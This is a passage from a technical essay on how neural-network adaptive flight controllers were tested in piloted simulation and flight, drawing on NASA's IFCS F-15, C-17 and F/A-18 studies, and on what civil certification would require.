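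The dead bands came from the rule for dividing commands between the elevators and ailerons. The controller had no information about the elevator failure, so it commanded the elevators to their limit before using the ailerons. If the elevators can move 20 degrees either way, for example, a command to reverse the aircraft's pitching motion has to pass through 40 degrees of useless elevator movement before the ailerons respond in the other direction.

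In another test, the stabiliser was stuck 3 degrees nose-down and the rudder was 5 degrees off centre. With the normal controls, pilots moved the column about four times as far in pitch as in the healthy aircraft. Every pilot asked the copilot to hold the necessary force, so a rating from the flying pilot alone would have understated the effort.

### Ranking three controllers on a C-17

Five Air Force and NASA pilots with C-17 experience then compared three ways of sharing commands among the control surfaces of a simulated C-17 military transport. The "daisy chain" used the usual surfaces to their limits before using any others. An optimiser calculated a new combination of surfaces as the commands changed. A fixed table brought in the other surfaces earlier than the daisy chain did.

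| Emergency | Result |
|---|---|
| All tail surfaces for pitch and yaw frozen, during landing | The table had the best and most consistent ratings |
| Ailerons and spoilers frozen, during landing | Average sideways rating 5.2 for the table and 6.6 for the daisy chain, with the optimiser in between |
| Two engines lost on one side, during take-off | Pilots slightly preferred the table |
| A series of failures, during a steep descent under attack | The optimiser averaged Level 1 and the other two Level 2 |

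The last emergency reversed the ranking. It began with a frozen stabiliser at 23,000 feet, followed by failures of the elevators, rudder, flaps, aileron and spoilers on the way down. With the table, the aircraft ran out of nose-up control during part of the descent, and the crew had to reconfigure it quickly. Results from the first three emergencies alone would have favoured the table without revealing this weakness.

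All three controllers were neural. Gundy-Burlet and colleagues left out the C-17's own controller because the simulator contained an early version that they thought did not represent the current aircraft. Leaving it out was better than a misleading comparison, but it means the ratings cannot show whether the neural controllers improved on conventional control. The pilots did say that the engine failure took less work to handle than in the real aircraft, which is useful testimony but not a measured comparison.

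### The IFCS test cards

The IFCS team organised its piloted simulations with test cards, which list the conditions the pilot should set up, the manoeuvres to fly and what to assess. Larson and colleagues report many cards for each of the three networks. The pilots flew the aircraft both healthy and with failures from the Dial-a-Gain menu, and they varied the manoeuvres and flight conditions. They also disengaged the network and dealt with faults inserted into the system.

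Larson and colleagues call all the results acceptable but don't give the ratings or the number of pilots. An aircraft rated 6 on the Cooper-Harper scale is still acceptable, though it needs improvement. Without the ratings, a reader cannot compare the three networks or tell which failures came close to being unacceptable.

Napolitano and colleagues report that in earlier simulations, pilots found too much cross-coupling after failures in the Generation 2 controller. The researchers added products of the rotation rates to the quantity the networks were trained to reduce, so that learning would also penalise motion about two axes at once. This noticeably reduced the coupling in further simulations. Their six-case comparison of networks had scored roll, pitch and yaw separately, so it was poorly suited to detecting coupling between axes.

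### The jolt when the network disconnects

Several test cards covered the jolt at disengagement. The pilot supplied the limits of 0.5 g sideways and 2 g vertically. In level flight at 1 g, the vertical limit permits anything from −1 g, which would lift a pilot against the straps, to 3 g. The sideways limit was stricter than the 1 g allowed in the larger flight envelope.

The jolt from disengaging the network depends on what the network has learned. In a healthy aircraft, the network's command is usually small, so removing it has little effect. After the network has adapted to a jammed stabilator, its command may be large and the aircraft may depend on it. On a thorough test card, the pilot therefore flies with the failure for some time before disengaging the network, then repeats the disengagement in a turn.

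In an experiment at Ames before the C-17 study, the neural controller handed over to a simpler system as soon as the wheels touched the runway. Gundy-Burlet and colleagues report that this sudden switch caused transients that pilots found hard to control. Tests that ended at touchdown would have missed this fault. In the C-17 study, the neural controller stayed on until the aircraft had slowed down, which gave acceptable results.

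The floating limiter, which helped enforce the pilot's limits, moved its window at different speeds before and after a failure. For pitch, the speed was 1 degree per second squared each second before any failure, 50 for the first three seconds after a stabilator locked at trim, and 90 after that. The slow speed gave strong protection while little correction was needed from the network, and the faster speeds let the network respond to the failure.

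The flight computers could choose among these settings because they had created the failure and therefore had data on its type and size. They would not have that data after real damage. The window might then stay in its slowest setting just as the network needed to make a large correction, and the limiter could disconnect the network. Piloted tests with failures from the menu cannot expose this weakness, even when the failure surprises the pilot, because the computers already have the data they need to choose a setting.

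### Test conditions that hide problems

IFCS pilots selected the failure on a cockpit display, so they knew which failure to expect. Cooper and Harper list surprise among the sources of stress that influence handling qualities. A forewarned pilot may hold the stick ready or avoid a sharp correction. Larson and colleagues write that the IFCS pilot must not pull the stick back faster than the floating limiter's window can move. Normal manoeuvres were possible within this limit, but a startled pilot might exceed it. In a simulator, an operator can choose the failure and its timing without telling the pilot, and can include some runs with no failure so that the pilot does not expect one every time.

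An easy task hides other faults. The C-17 pilots noticed the daisy chain's dead bands when making fine corrections near the ground, but the dead bands might not have troubled them in a slow turn at altitude. The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Handling Qualities* recommends repeatable tasks that require control inputs fast enough to stress the system and that last long enough to separate the initial response from the settled one. For a learning controller, it makes sense to take one rating soon after the failure and another after the network has adapted, because a single rating at the end could miss a dangerous first few seconds if the final state was good.

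The cockpit matters as well. Larson and colleagues describe a projected outside view in the IFCS simulator but mention no motion system. In a fixed cockpit, instruments can record a sideways jolt of 0.5 g, but the pilot can't feel it or have an arm thrown against the stick. A moving cockpit helps only briefly. To sustain a sideways acceleration of 0.5 g for one second, it would have to travel

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 9.81 \times 1^2 \approx 2.5 \text{ metres}$$

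and would then need more room to stop. (It can also tilt to imitate a steady sideways force, but tilting quickly creates a false sensation of rolling.) Bailey and colleagues advise teams to identify such limitations and to let pilots first fly a simulated version of an aircraft they already know, so that they can judge the simulator before judging the controller.

### How much a few pilots can cover

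Suppose one pilot in ten would fall into an oscillation with a particular controller. The chance that five pilots all avoid it is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so a study the size of the C-17 one would more likely miss the problem than find it. Twelve pilots would miss it 28 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it would take 29 pilots. Repeating the task with the same five pilots would show how consistent each one is, but would add little information about pilots who fly differently.

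Pilots can also fly only a limited number of cases. The IFCS had three networks, 14 aircraft states on the published menu, two flight conditions for demonstrating adaptation and two main piloted tasks, which makes 168 combinations. At ten minutes each, one pilot would need 28 hours to fly every combination once, and six pilots flying each one twice would need 336 hours in total. These figures leave out different failure times and earlier manoeuvres, which batch simulation can vary easily.

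Piloted testing is a poor way to estimate how often a controller fails, but a good way to examine a difficult case closely. The 747 landings, for example, revealed safe recoveries, faster column movements and the need for a copilot's help, and a pass-or-fail count would not have shown all three. What the tests reveal depends heavily on which cases the pilots fly. Bailey and colleagues recommend deliberately searching for handling problems, and note that managers often resist because the search looks like an attempt to prove that the design has failed. Batch runs can identify the failures with the smallest stability margins and the manoeuvres that leave the network with the largest weights. Pilots can then fly those cases, without warning, in a task that demands tight control.

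## Comparing the simulations with flight

Every simulator result described so far depends on a mathematical model of the F-15, and only flying the aircraft could show whether that model was right. The flights of Generations 2 and 2a therefore tested the simulator as well as the networks. These flights continued into 2008, according to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), a survey of the field.

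### Replaying a flight in the simulator

The most direct comparison uses the pilot's control movements. Engineers record the movements of the stick, pedals and throttle in flight, set the simulator to the same speed and altitude, and feed the recordings into it. They freeze the same control surface at the same moment as in the flight, then plot the aircraft's and simulator's responses together.

Larson and colleagues publish one such comparison for Generation 2a, at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, in which the left stabilator froze at its trim position 7.5 seconds into the manoeuvre. The simulated angle of attack, bank angle, rotation rates, and roll and pitch commands from the network followed the flight data closely. The yaw command did not, but Larson and colleagues point out that it was very small and that yaw is hard to match even in a healthy aircraft. They show the curves but give no numerical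 measure of the error.

This test is demanding in one respect, because nothing in the recording corrects the simulator when it drifts. A steady error of 0.5 degrees per second in the simulated roll rate becomes a 10-degree error in bank angle after 20 seconds.

In another respect it is lenient, because feedback hides modelling errors. In a simple feedback loop with gain $L$, the aircraft achieves a fraction

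$$\frac{L}{1+L}$$

of the commanded motion. With $L = 10$, that is 0.909. If the real control surfaces are 20 per cent more powerful than the model assumes, $L$ becomes 12 and the fraction becomes 0.923, so the motion changes by only about 1.5 per cent. The surfaces, however, move about 15 per cent less to produce it. A modelling error is therefore easier to see in the commands than in the motion.

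*A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) reports this pattern in a drone flown by a neural controller. The drone's position and velocity in flight largely agreed with simulation, but the controller's motor commands differed more. The researchers blamed inaccurate estimates of how quickly the motors respond. The F-15's mismatch was also in a command, for yaw, rather than in the motion. It hardly mattered in that manoeuvre, but one that needed more yaw correction would have better tested whether it mattered in general.

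Replaying a recording also leaves out the pilot's reactions to the simulated aircraft. If the pilot oscillated in flight, the oscillation is already in the recorded stick movements. The method can check the models of the aircraft and controller, but it can't predict whether a pilot will have trouble flying the aircraft with that controller.

### Formation flying with a frozen stabilator

Two test pilots had found such trouble in the 2006 flights of Generation 2. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes how each pilot flew in formation at 1 g, moving into position and then holding it precisely. They did this with a healthy aircraft, with the left stabilator frozen, and with the stabilator frozen while the network adapted.

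Both pilots gave the healthy aircraft a Cooper-Harper rating of 2 for precise tracking. The table shows their tracking ratings after the failure. With adaptation on, Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately.

| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Adaptation off | Adaptation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later date | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
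| −2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A's two ratings without adaptation show how much practice matters. On the first attempt, the pilot found the aircraft unpredictable in pitch and prone to oscillation, and testing was interrupted that day before the network could be switched on. When the pilot flew with the same failure on a later date, still without the network, the rating improved by two points. If the first flight had continued as planned, some of the improvement from practice might have been attributed to the network.

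Bosworth and Williams-Hayes call the later ratings disappointingly benign, because the team had expected the failure to degrade handling enough for the network to improve it substantially. Most ratings without adaptation were already 3, which is in Level 1, the top level, so they could not improve by a full level.

The failure changed the aircraft considerably. Pilots made frequency sweeps to measure the response. With the stabilator frozen and adaptation off, moving the stick in pitch produced more roll rate than pitch rate. The pilots compensated by unconsciously moving the stick diagonally. This made pitch and roll rates rise and fall together, which could affect how the network adjusted its weights.

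Adaptation helped in pitch. With the stabilator at −2 degrees, Pilot A described the aircraft as less sluggish and more like the healthy one. The measured weights support this description, since they moved the peak of the pitch response from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second and reduced the unwanted roll from pitch commands by about 30 per cent near that frequency.

Pilot B gave ratings of 7 because of a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, which Pilot A did not report with the network on in roll. Generation 2 made Pilot B's aircraft one handling level worse with the stabilator at trim and two levels worse with it at −2 degrees.

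### A roll oscillation caused by a pitch weight

A smaller failure, not the largest, caused the oscillation. In both simulation and flight, all three stabilator positions gave almost the same response to small stick movements once the aircraft was back in trim. The differences between Pilot B's flights therefore probably came from what the network had learned.

To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes fixed the weights recorded at the end of each formation task in a linear model of the aircraft and controller, then calculated the response to the stick. Unlike the others, the two flights rated 7 had a roll response that dropped sharply when the stick moved faster than about 0.6 to 0.8 cycles per second. A normal aircraft's roll response declines gradually.

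The main cause was a weight that fed the roll command into the pitch axis. This weight helped cancel some of the unwanted pitching that followed a roll command. But with one stabilator frozen, a pitch command also rolls the aircraft, so the correction altered the roll response. Setting the weight to zero in the model made the roll response look normal again but increased the unwanted pitching.

A weight in the roll network could have solved the problem without that drawback. It had reached −0.15 in one of the two flights. In the model, increasing its magnitude to its limit of −0.5 restored the desired roll response with no apparent downside. In the flight at −4 degrees, the same weight had offset the harmful pitch weight, and Pilot B had no oscillation. A larger failure jolts the aircraft more at first, which may have made the roll network learn more at the start.

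The roll weight had stayed small because the roll errors, even during the oscillation, were within the dead zone, below the threshold for learning. The team had set each threshold at 120 per cent of the errors seen during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulated healthy aircraft. This ensured that the network would not adapt in a healthy aircraft, but it did not guarantee a response to a harmful oscillation in a damaged one.

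### What the simulations had predicted

Simulation results published before or during the flight programme had been encouraging. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues (2006) reported that the networks improved tracking and reduced cross-coupling after both aerodynamic and control-surface failures. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes do not report that any simulation had predicted the roll oscillation. (Larson and colleagues mention a tendency to oscillate in simulation with the largest stabilator lock, but that was in their account of the later Generation 2a tests, and Pilot B's oscillations occurred with the two smaller ones.)

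The linear model reproduced the unusual roll response when given the weights from flight. Without adaptation, it had also predicted most of the measured responses well, but it was less accurate for the pitch rate caused by moving the stick in roll, especially when the movements were slow. This response is part of the coupling that the troublesome weight was meant to cancel, so an aerodynamic error may have contributed.

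Even so, the model was good enough to show the problem. The earlier tests had probably lacked the set of weights needed to reveal it, which came from a particular pilot's stick movements in a particular task. More piloted simulation, with more pilots and an analysis of the weights each one produced, could have exposed the fault before flight.

### An aircraft more stable than its model

The simulated canard failures revealed an error in the aerodynamic model that more simulation could not have found. Bosworth reports in the slides *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* that the real aircraft was more stable than the model predicted, so the failure destabilised it less than planned.

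A simple equation shows the effect. Let $M$ be the aircraft's tendency to pitch further away from steady flight after a disturbance, let $d$ be the strength of the canards' effect, and let $k$ be the canard multiplier on the failure menu:

$$M = d\,(1-k) + e$$

The term $e$ is the difference between the real aircraft and the model. In the model, $e = 0$, so the aircraft is neutral with the normal canard schedule, where $k = 1$. With $d = 1$, for example, the model predicts $M = 1.5$ at a multiplier of −0.5. If the real aircraft is more stable, with $e = -0.5$, the same setting gives only $M = 1$, which the model predicts for a multiplier of 0. The team would have to select −1 to produce the intended failure.

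The real aircraft was more stable than the model, so the error was in the safer direction. If the aircraft had been less stable, a setting that looked manageable in thousands of simulated runs could have been dangerous in flight. Bosworth writes that, as a precaution, the team made the multiplier more negative in steps, checking the aircraft without adaptation before trying each step with adaptation. The team also changed the software to allow stronger failures, and eventually flew a multiplier of −1.75 without adaptation and −1.5 with it.

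These flights gave the best evidence that adaptation helped. The table converts Bosworth's gain margins from decibels into the percentage by which the pitch loop's gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate, expressed as an angle.

| Canard multiplier | Gain reduction tolerated, adaptation off | Gain reduction tolerated, adaptation on | Phase margin, off | Phase margin, on |
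|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 12.4° | not flown |

Falling gain is dangerous because an unstable aircraft needs a minimum amount of feedback to stay under control. As the failure grew, the margin above that minimum almost disappeared without adaptation, but the network raised the gain and kept a useful margin at every setting flown.

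The phase margins greatly overstate the improvement, because adaptation also made the loop faster. The extra delay that the loop could tolerate is the phase margin, in radians, divided by the frequency at which Bosworth measured it. With adaptation, this delay rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds at a multiplier of −1.5. At −0.5, the mildest failure in the table, it fell slightly, from 0.24 to 0.21 seconds, although the loop became more tolerant of lost gain.

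Bosworth calculated the margins from the aircraft's measured response and a model of the control system, rather than measuring them directly, because the aircraft could not inject a programmed test signal into the stabilators. The calculation used each network weight's average value during the frequency sweep. A check against the measured response to the stick gave an excellent match. The margins apply only to the weights the network had learned in a fixed series of manoeuvres, from small stick taps to 4 g turns.

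Pilots liked the adaptation during milder canard failures. At a multiplier of 0.2, the networks made pitch rate follow the pilot's command more closely in formation flight, and one pilot called the aircraft "much more predictable". The team had not finished the formation and target-tracking evaluations for the strongest failures when Bosworth wrote the 2008 paper, so the better margins in those cases don't establish an improvement in handling level.

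### The Generation 2a redesign

Generation 2a removed the error controller's output from the network's inputs because this input had made one weight grow whenever an error persisted. According to Burken and colleagues, this change led to others. The network had learned quickly from the removed input because it was so closely related to the error. Without it, the network learned too slowly from the small errors of precise tracking, so the designers raised the adaptation gain. A high gain could cause violent changes during large manoeuvres, so they added the formula that reduces it when the input signals are large.

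The roll oscillation led to a change in the dead zones. In Generation 2, each input had its own threshold. Recordings from one flight showed that the threshold for the first roll input blocked nearly all the error, while the threshold for the sixth let nearly all of it through, so the weights in one network were adjusted using different information. Generation 2a used a single roll threshold of 2 degrees per second.

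To check the new threshold, the engineers fed the recorded Generation 2 signals into the Generation 2a network. The weight that had barely changed in flight now adjusted continuously. This test showed that the network would have learned during the oscillation, but not whether it would have stopped the oscillation, because its output could not affect the recorded motion.

In yaw, Generation 2 learned from the rudder command, and the aircraft still slid sideways after a stabilator failure. Generation 2a instead learned from the difference between the desired and measured sideslip, and its old weights decayed.

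The team then compared the designs in flight with the left stabilator frozen at trim. In one task, the pilot rolled from one bank angle to another and stopped there.

| | No adaptation | Generation 2 | Generation 2a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest roll-rate error | about 14° per second | about the same or worse | 7° per second |
| Average rating, precise formation tracking | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Pilots never repeat their stick movements exactly, so Burken and colleagues also compared the average and the spread of the roll and pitch errors. Generation 2a was the best of the three on these measures too.

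Burken and colleagues state in their closing slides that ratings improved by one level with Generation 2a. The averages nominally support this, since 4 is in Level 2 and 3 is in Level 1. But the earlier ratings average 4 only if they include the 5 that Pilot A gave before becoming familiar with the failure. Without it, the average is 3.5, the boundary between the levels. The Generation 2 average also appears to come from only two ratings, a 3 and Pilot B's 7 in roll. Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more data.

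Generation 2 did not improve handling by one level after a stabilator failure. Generation 2a may have done so when the stabilator was frozen at trim, but the published ratings are too few to establish this. The reduction in tracking error is stronger evidence that the redesign worked.

### Simpler controllers on an F/A-18

NASA continued this research on a modified F/A-18 fighter and completed the adaptive-control flights in January 2011. In 2009 it had asked researchers for ideas, and one resulting priority was to find simple adaptive controllers that would be easier to verify. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, describes three designs, none of which adapted in yaw.

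The simplest had in effect one adjustable number for roll and one for pitch. For roll, it added an acceleration

$$\dot{p}_a = \hat{\theta}\,p$$

to the command, where $p$ is the measured roll rate and $\hat{\theta}$ is the adjustable number. Leaving out fixed constants, it learned according to

$$\dot{\hat{\theta}} = \Gamma\,(p_m - p)\,p$$

where $p_m$ is the desired roll rate and $\Gamma$ is the learning rate. If the aircraft rolls too slowly, $\hat{\theta}$ rises and the controller commands more roll.

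This design worked well in simulation when one number could correct for the effect of the damage. With other kinds of damage, or when the pilot moved the stick quickly, some error always remained. The controller kept adapting to this error until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft became unstable. The team found this fault before flight by tuning the designs with deliberately aggressive pilot inputs.

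The second design slowed learning during large motions and damped oscillations in the adjustable numbers. The third added another adjustable number for each axis to correct for disturbances such as coupling between pitch and roll.

Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues report in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity* how the three designs handled coupled failures. In one of these failures, software added part of the roll command to the pitch command. They chose this direction because a US Air Force study had found that pitching caused by roll commands degrades handling three times as much as the same amount of rolling caused by pitch commands. Pilots lined up a mark in their display with the wingtip of an aircraft two lengths ahead, and had to keep it there for 80 per cent of the time to achieve the desired performance.

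With this failure, handling was Level 2 without adaptation and Level 1 with the most complex of the three designs. That design also helped when the left stabilator froze. Three pilots flew the first failure and two flew the second. Performance generally improved as the designs became more complex.

All three were still far simpler than the IFCS networks. If each adjustable number can take a low, middle or high value, two numbers have 9 combinations and four have 81, compared with about 94 billion for Generation 2's 23 weights. A team could test all 81 at several flight conditions. However, the evaluations by Hanson and colleagues used controllers tuned for a single speed and altitude, so the flights did not show how well the designs worked at others.

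### Errors shared by every run

The F/A-18 team could start with a simulator that matched the aircraft well. Miller found in *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* that the non-adaptive controller's flight results agreed well with the simulation predictions. Such comparisons matter because running more simulations reduces sampling error but does not correct errors in the simulator itself.

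Suppose engineers use $n$ runs to estimate an aircraft's average stability margin. The results scatter with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and an error in the aerodynamic model shifts all of them by $b$. The typical error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + b^2}$$

If simulation results have a scatter of 1 decibel and a shift of 1.5 decibels, averaging 100 runs gives a typical error of 1.503 decibels, and averaging 10,000 runs gives 1.500. A single flight measurement with the same scatter and no shift has a typical error of 1 decibel. Full combination coverage would not reduce the simulation error caused by the shift either, because every combination would use the same wrong aerodynamics.

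Varying the model's parameters at random helps only if the model includes the effect that causes the error. In *End-to-end Neural Network Based Quadcopter control* (2023), a drone dived more in flight than in simulation. Measurements revealed a pitching moment that the model could not represent with any parameter values. The F-15's error was easier to include because engineers can add a range of values for $e$ to the stability equation. They would still need flight data, or a good independent estimate, to set the width of that range.

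## Judging whether the testing was enough

How much testing is enough depends on the decision it has to support. NASA had to decide whether a test crew could safely fly one modified F-15 with a neural controller. An aviation authority would have to decide whether to allow such a controller in airliners, whose passengers have not agreed to take part in an experiment. The project was meant to help with both decisions, since NASA wrote in a 2002 fact sheet that it expected the flights to prove the process for testing learning networks as well as the networks' performance.

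### The case for a research flight

NASA's papers give each reason for flying separately, mostly as a description of a safety feature. Together, the reasons form an argument with six premises. Its conclusion, also an inference, is that a wrong command from the network was unlikely to injure the crew or damage the aircraft.

| Premise | What NASA stated | What has to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft stays within a limited envelope | The flight computers disconnect the network at fixed limits | They do so early enough at every limit |
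| The team knows each failure in advance | The crew selects it from a menu, on an undamaged aircraft | Its effects are close to those the model predicts |
| A network fault can do only limited harm | Simulated hardovers stay within the limits on load and acceleration | Slow and oscillating faults are no worse |
| The crew can return to conventional control | Disengagements in flight were benign | The return is safe from any state the network could cause |
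| The structure has strength to spare | The team did not fly conditions with predicted loads above 70 per cent (later 80 per cent) of design limit load | The margin is larger than the error in the prediction |
| People can catch what the monitors miss | The control room watches the weights, and the pilot can disengage the network | They recognise trouble in time |

The evidence for a safe return to conventional control is the most direct, because much of it comes from flight. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that pilots deliberately disengaged the network in 3 g turns, half-stick rolls and 3 g rolling reversals before they evaluated handling. All the transients were benign. Most structural loads stayed below 70 per cent of design limit load, although a few on the ailerons reached 84 per cent.

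Those few loads are a useful check on the margin. If the team kept to its rule and flew only where the predicted load was 70 per cent or less, the real load was at least 20 per cent above the prediction. The same error under the later 80 per cent rule would have produced a load of 96 per cent, still inside the limit but only just. (The adjustments to the loads model may have reduced the error by then.)

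Larson and colleagues state the premise about conventional control more strongly, writing that any problem with the network would result in a return to the conventional control laws. That goes further than the evidence, because Generation 2's roll oscillation was a problem with the network and lasted long enough for a pilot to rate the handling a 7.

The conventional system can fail too. Bomben and colleagues mention that a control channel failed in flight and ended one mission early. The aircraft could tolerate this failure because it had four channels, so the team could rely on the conventional system in a way it could not rely on the single research computer.

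### Building up to the difficult cases

The crew approached each test condition in steps. Pilots first flew the research controller around the flight envelope, using sharp taps of the stick and doublets, then switched on the neural networks with no failures present. They next tested weakened canard schedules, and finally a locked stabilator. Within each type of failure, they started with the case the team expected to be mildest.

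This approach assumes that failures predicted to be more severe will cause more trouble. That is reasonable for structural loads, but it turned out to be wrong for handling. Of the three stabilator locks it flew, the team had expected the one at trim to be the mildest and the one at −4 degrees to be the worst, but Pilot B's roll oscillations occurred at trim and at −2 degrees, not at −4. A good result at one step was therefore weak evidence about the next, and the pilots needed their other protections at every step. In formation, for example, they stayed two aircraft widths from the other aircraft, further than normal, in case the network disconnected unexpectedly.

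The crew and control room also guarded against selecting the wrong failure. Engaging the network with a failure could take 14 switch and button actions. Before each selection, the control room gave clearance, the crew member confirmed the choice aloud, and the control room checked it against the aircraft's instruments. If something went wrong later, the pilot had three ways to disengage.

Larson and colleagues describe control-room displays that plotted the weights for each axis as they changed. If the aircraft exceeded an envelope limit, that limit turned red and stayed red until the pilot reset the system. An engineer could use the plots to spot a slowly growing weight, which the floating limiter might miss, but would find it much harder to tell whether the growth was dangerous. The team traced Pilot B's oscillation to a pitch weight only afterwards, by analysing the recorded weights in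 a model.

### Why the argument works for a network that learns nothing

If the engineers had replaced the network with a program that always output zero, all six premises would still be true and the flights would be at least as safe, but the controller would no longer adapt to anything. The argument therefore cannot show that the real network adapts correctly. This is also a strength, because the team could justify the flights without first proving that the learning worked.

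The need for a safe return to conventional control also limited which failures the team could test in flight. Bomben and colleagues explain that they ruled out stabilator locks beyond 4 degrees because the transient would be too great if the aircraft suddenly reverted to its normal controls, for example after a detected fault or an encounter with another aircraft's wake. The largest failure they could test was therefore set by what the crew could safely handle without the network, not by what the network could handle. An emergency in which the pilot needs adaptive control is, almost by definition, beyond that limit.

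After unforeseen damage, the premises no longer support the conclusion:

- The damage may take the aircraft outside the envelope, where the monitors disconnect the network.
- The flight computers have no menu entry from which to choose suitable limiter settings.
- Returning to conventional control means returning to laws designed for an intact aircraft.
- A load well within the design limit may break a damaged wing.
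- An airliner has no control room full of engineers watching its weights.

A hazard analysis can reveal this kind of problem before flight. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) reports the first use of the STPA method on a neural controller with run-time assurance, a protective system that can override the controller in operation. In STPA, analysts treat safety as a control problem. They consider how each control action could be unsafe if it is missing, occurs when it should not, comes too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time.

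Applied to disengagement on the F-15, the method would produce a list such as this:

| Disengagement | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Does not happen | A command grows slowly inside the limiter's window |
| Happens when it should not | The pilot loses help that the damaged aircraft needs |
| Happens too late | The load factor keeps rising after the network disconnects |
| Ends too soon | The crew re-engages the network with the same harmful weights |

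The IFCS tests covered late disengagement thoroughly, but in an airliner with real damage, unwanted disengagement could be more dangerous than anything else in the table.

### What civil certification would ask

The American rules for airliners require failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". Belcastro gives this as a probability of one in a billion or less. For an adaptive controller, the total probability has two parts:

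$$P = P(D)\,P(F \mid D) + P(H)\,P(F \mid H)$$

Here $D$ means the aircraft is damaged, $H$ means it is healthy, and $F$ means the controller causes or fails to prevent the loss of the aircraft.

Suppose, for illustration, that serious damage occurs on one flight in a million. The first part is then below one in a billion if the controller fails in fewer than one damage case in a thousand. By the earlier calculation for random sampling, about 3,000 simulation runs without a failure would support a failure rate that low, provided the simulator and the assumed range of damage were right.

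The rarity of damage barely helps with the second part, because nearly every flight is in a healthy aircraft. The controller must cause fewer than one loss per billion flights in healthy aircraft. Testing alone can't show this, because random sampling would take about three billion runs without a failure, or some 2,850 years of simulated flight at 30 seconds a run. Jacklin also warns that software designed to rescue a damaged aircraft could make a healthy one unflyable.

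One way to reduce this risk is to leave the controller off until the pilot turns it on. Jacklin suggests that such a system might qualify for a lower safety category, as a tool for the pilot, and gives the example of an autopilot in Cirrus light aircraft. It has a button that levels the wings, and can recover from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. But a pilot would have to recognise the damage and press the button in time, and a learning controller would have to start from untrained weights in the middle of an emergency.

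### Jacklin's gaps

In 2008, Jacklin examined other obstacles to certifying adaptive controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked developers to follow DO-178B or show compliance in some other way. Since nobody had defined the other ways, developers generally treated the DO-178B guidance as a set of requirements. Jacklin sorted it into 25 topics and judged six of them harder for adaptive software: performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the certification plan and the records kept during development.

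The first difficulty is that the requirements for an adaptive controller may be known only "notionally", as Jacklin writes. The earlier example, "adapt adequately to a jammed stabilator", is one such requirement. Designers of a conventional controller, by contrast, can specify a gain margin or phase margin before they write any code.

Test cases depend on the requirements. A certification plan needs a table of test points, a reason for choosing each one, and an explanation of why together they give adequate coverage. The developer should also write the procedures and pass criteria before the code. Jacklin accepts that a research programme can't work like this. For example, the IFCS team designed the floating limiter only after simulations showed it was needed, so tests written before the code would not have covered it.

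Performance measures are the least settled part of judging whether the testing was enough. Stability margins do not stay constant while a network is learning, and Bosworth's repeated frequency sweep showed that tracking can improve while a margin shrinks, so one measure is not enough.

Jacklin suggests testing the learning separately, on an artificial aircraft model for which the correct answer is known. For example, engineers could give a one-weight network a model in which a weight of 0.4 exactly cancels the error. They could then measure how close the weight gets to 0.4, how long it takes, and how sensor noise affects it. A learning rule that failed this test would be hard to trust on a real aircraft. Passing would be less informative because, as Jacklin acknowledges, the method can't verify a network with many equally good sets of weights.

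Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B, even for adaptive software. Jacklin agrees that a developer can write all the necessary documents, but DO-178B provides no measure of whether the plans in them are adequate. The FAA must judge that, along with a designated engineering representative, an engineer it authorises to assess compliance. They normally compare a plan with earlier ones that worked, but no learning flight controller had ever been certified.

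DO-178B does contain measures of adequacy for testing code (statement, decision and MC/DC coverage), but it has no equivalent for learning. Two developers could submit test plans for the same neural controller, one with the IFCS team's 28 combinations of failures and network options and the other with all 450 or so configurations. Both plans could trace every test to a requirement and achieve full MC/DC, and the guidance would provide no way to determine whether 28 was too few or 450 was enough.

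The IFCS project did not need an outside body to judge whether its testing was enough. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* lists NASA Dryden as responsible for both flight safety and mission success. Dryden's staff could rely on their own experience of the aircraft and stop a flight when they disliked what they saw. A certification authority, by contrast, has to approve thousands of flights it will not observe.

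### How much several kinds of evidence add up to

A natural response is to combine mathematical analysis, simulation, code checks and flight tests so that they make up for each other's weaknesses. Jacklin and colleagues recommended a combination in 2005, but ended their paper by warning that nobody knows how much more confidence to place in several tools than in one. They borrowed the point from the software researcher Heimdahl, who had made it about running several versions of a program side by side.

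A calculation shows why. Suppose each of three methods misses 10 per cent of faults. If they miss faults independently, all three miss the same fault only 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that 5 per cent of faults are invisible to all three, perhaps because all three use the same aerodynamic data, and that each method misses the remaining faults independently, often enough to keep its own total at 10 per cent. Together they miss

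$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0526^3 \approx 0.0501$$

or about 5 per cent, which is 50 times as many as before. Adding a third method to the first two would have reduced the figure only from 5.3 to 5.0 per cent. The 1999 nozzle error was a fault of this kind for any test that used the same data as the network.

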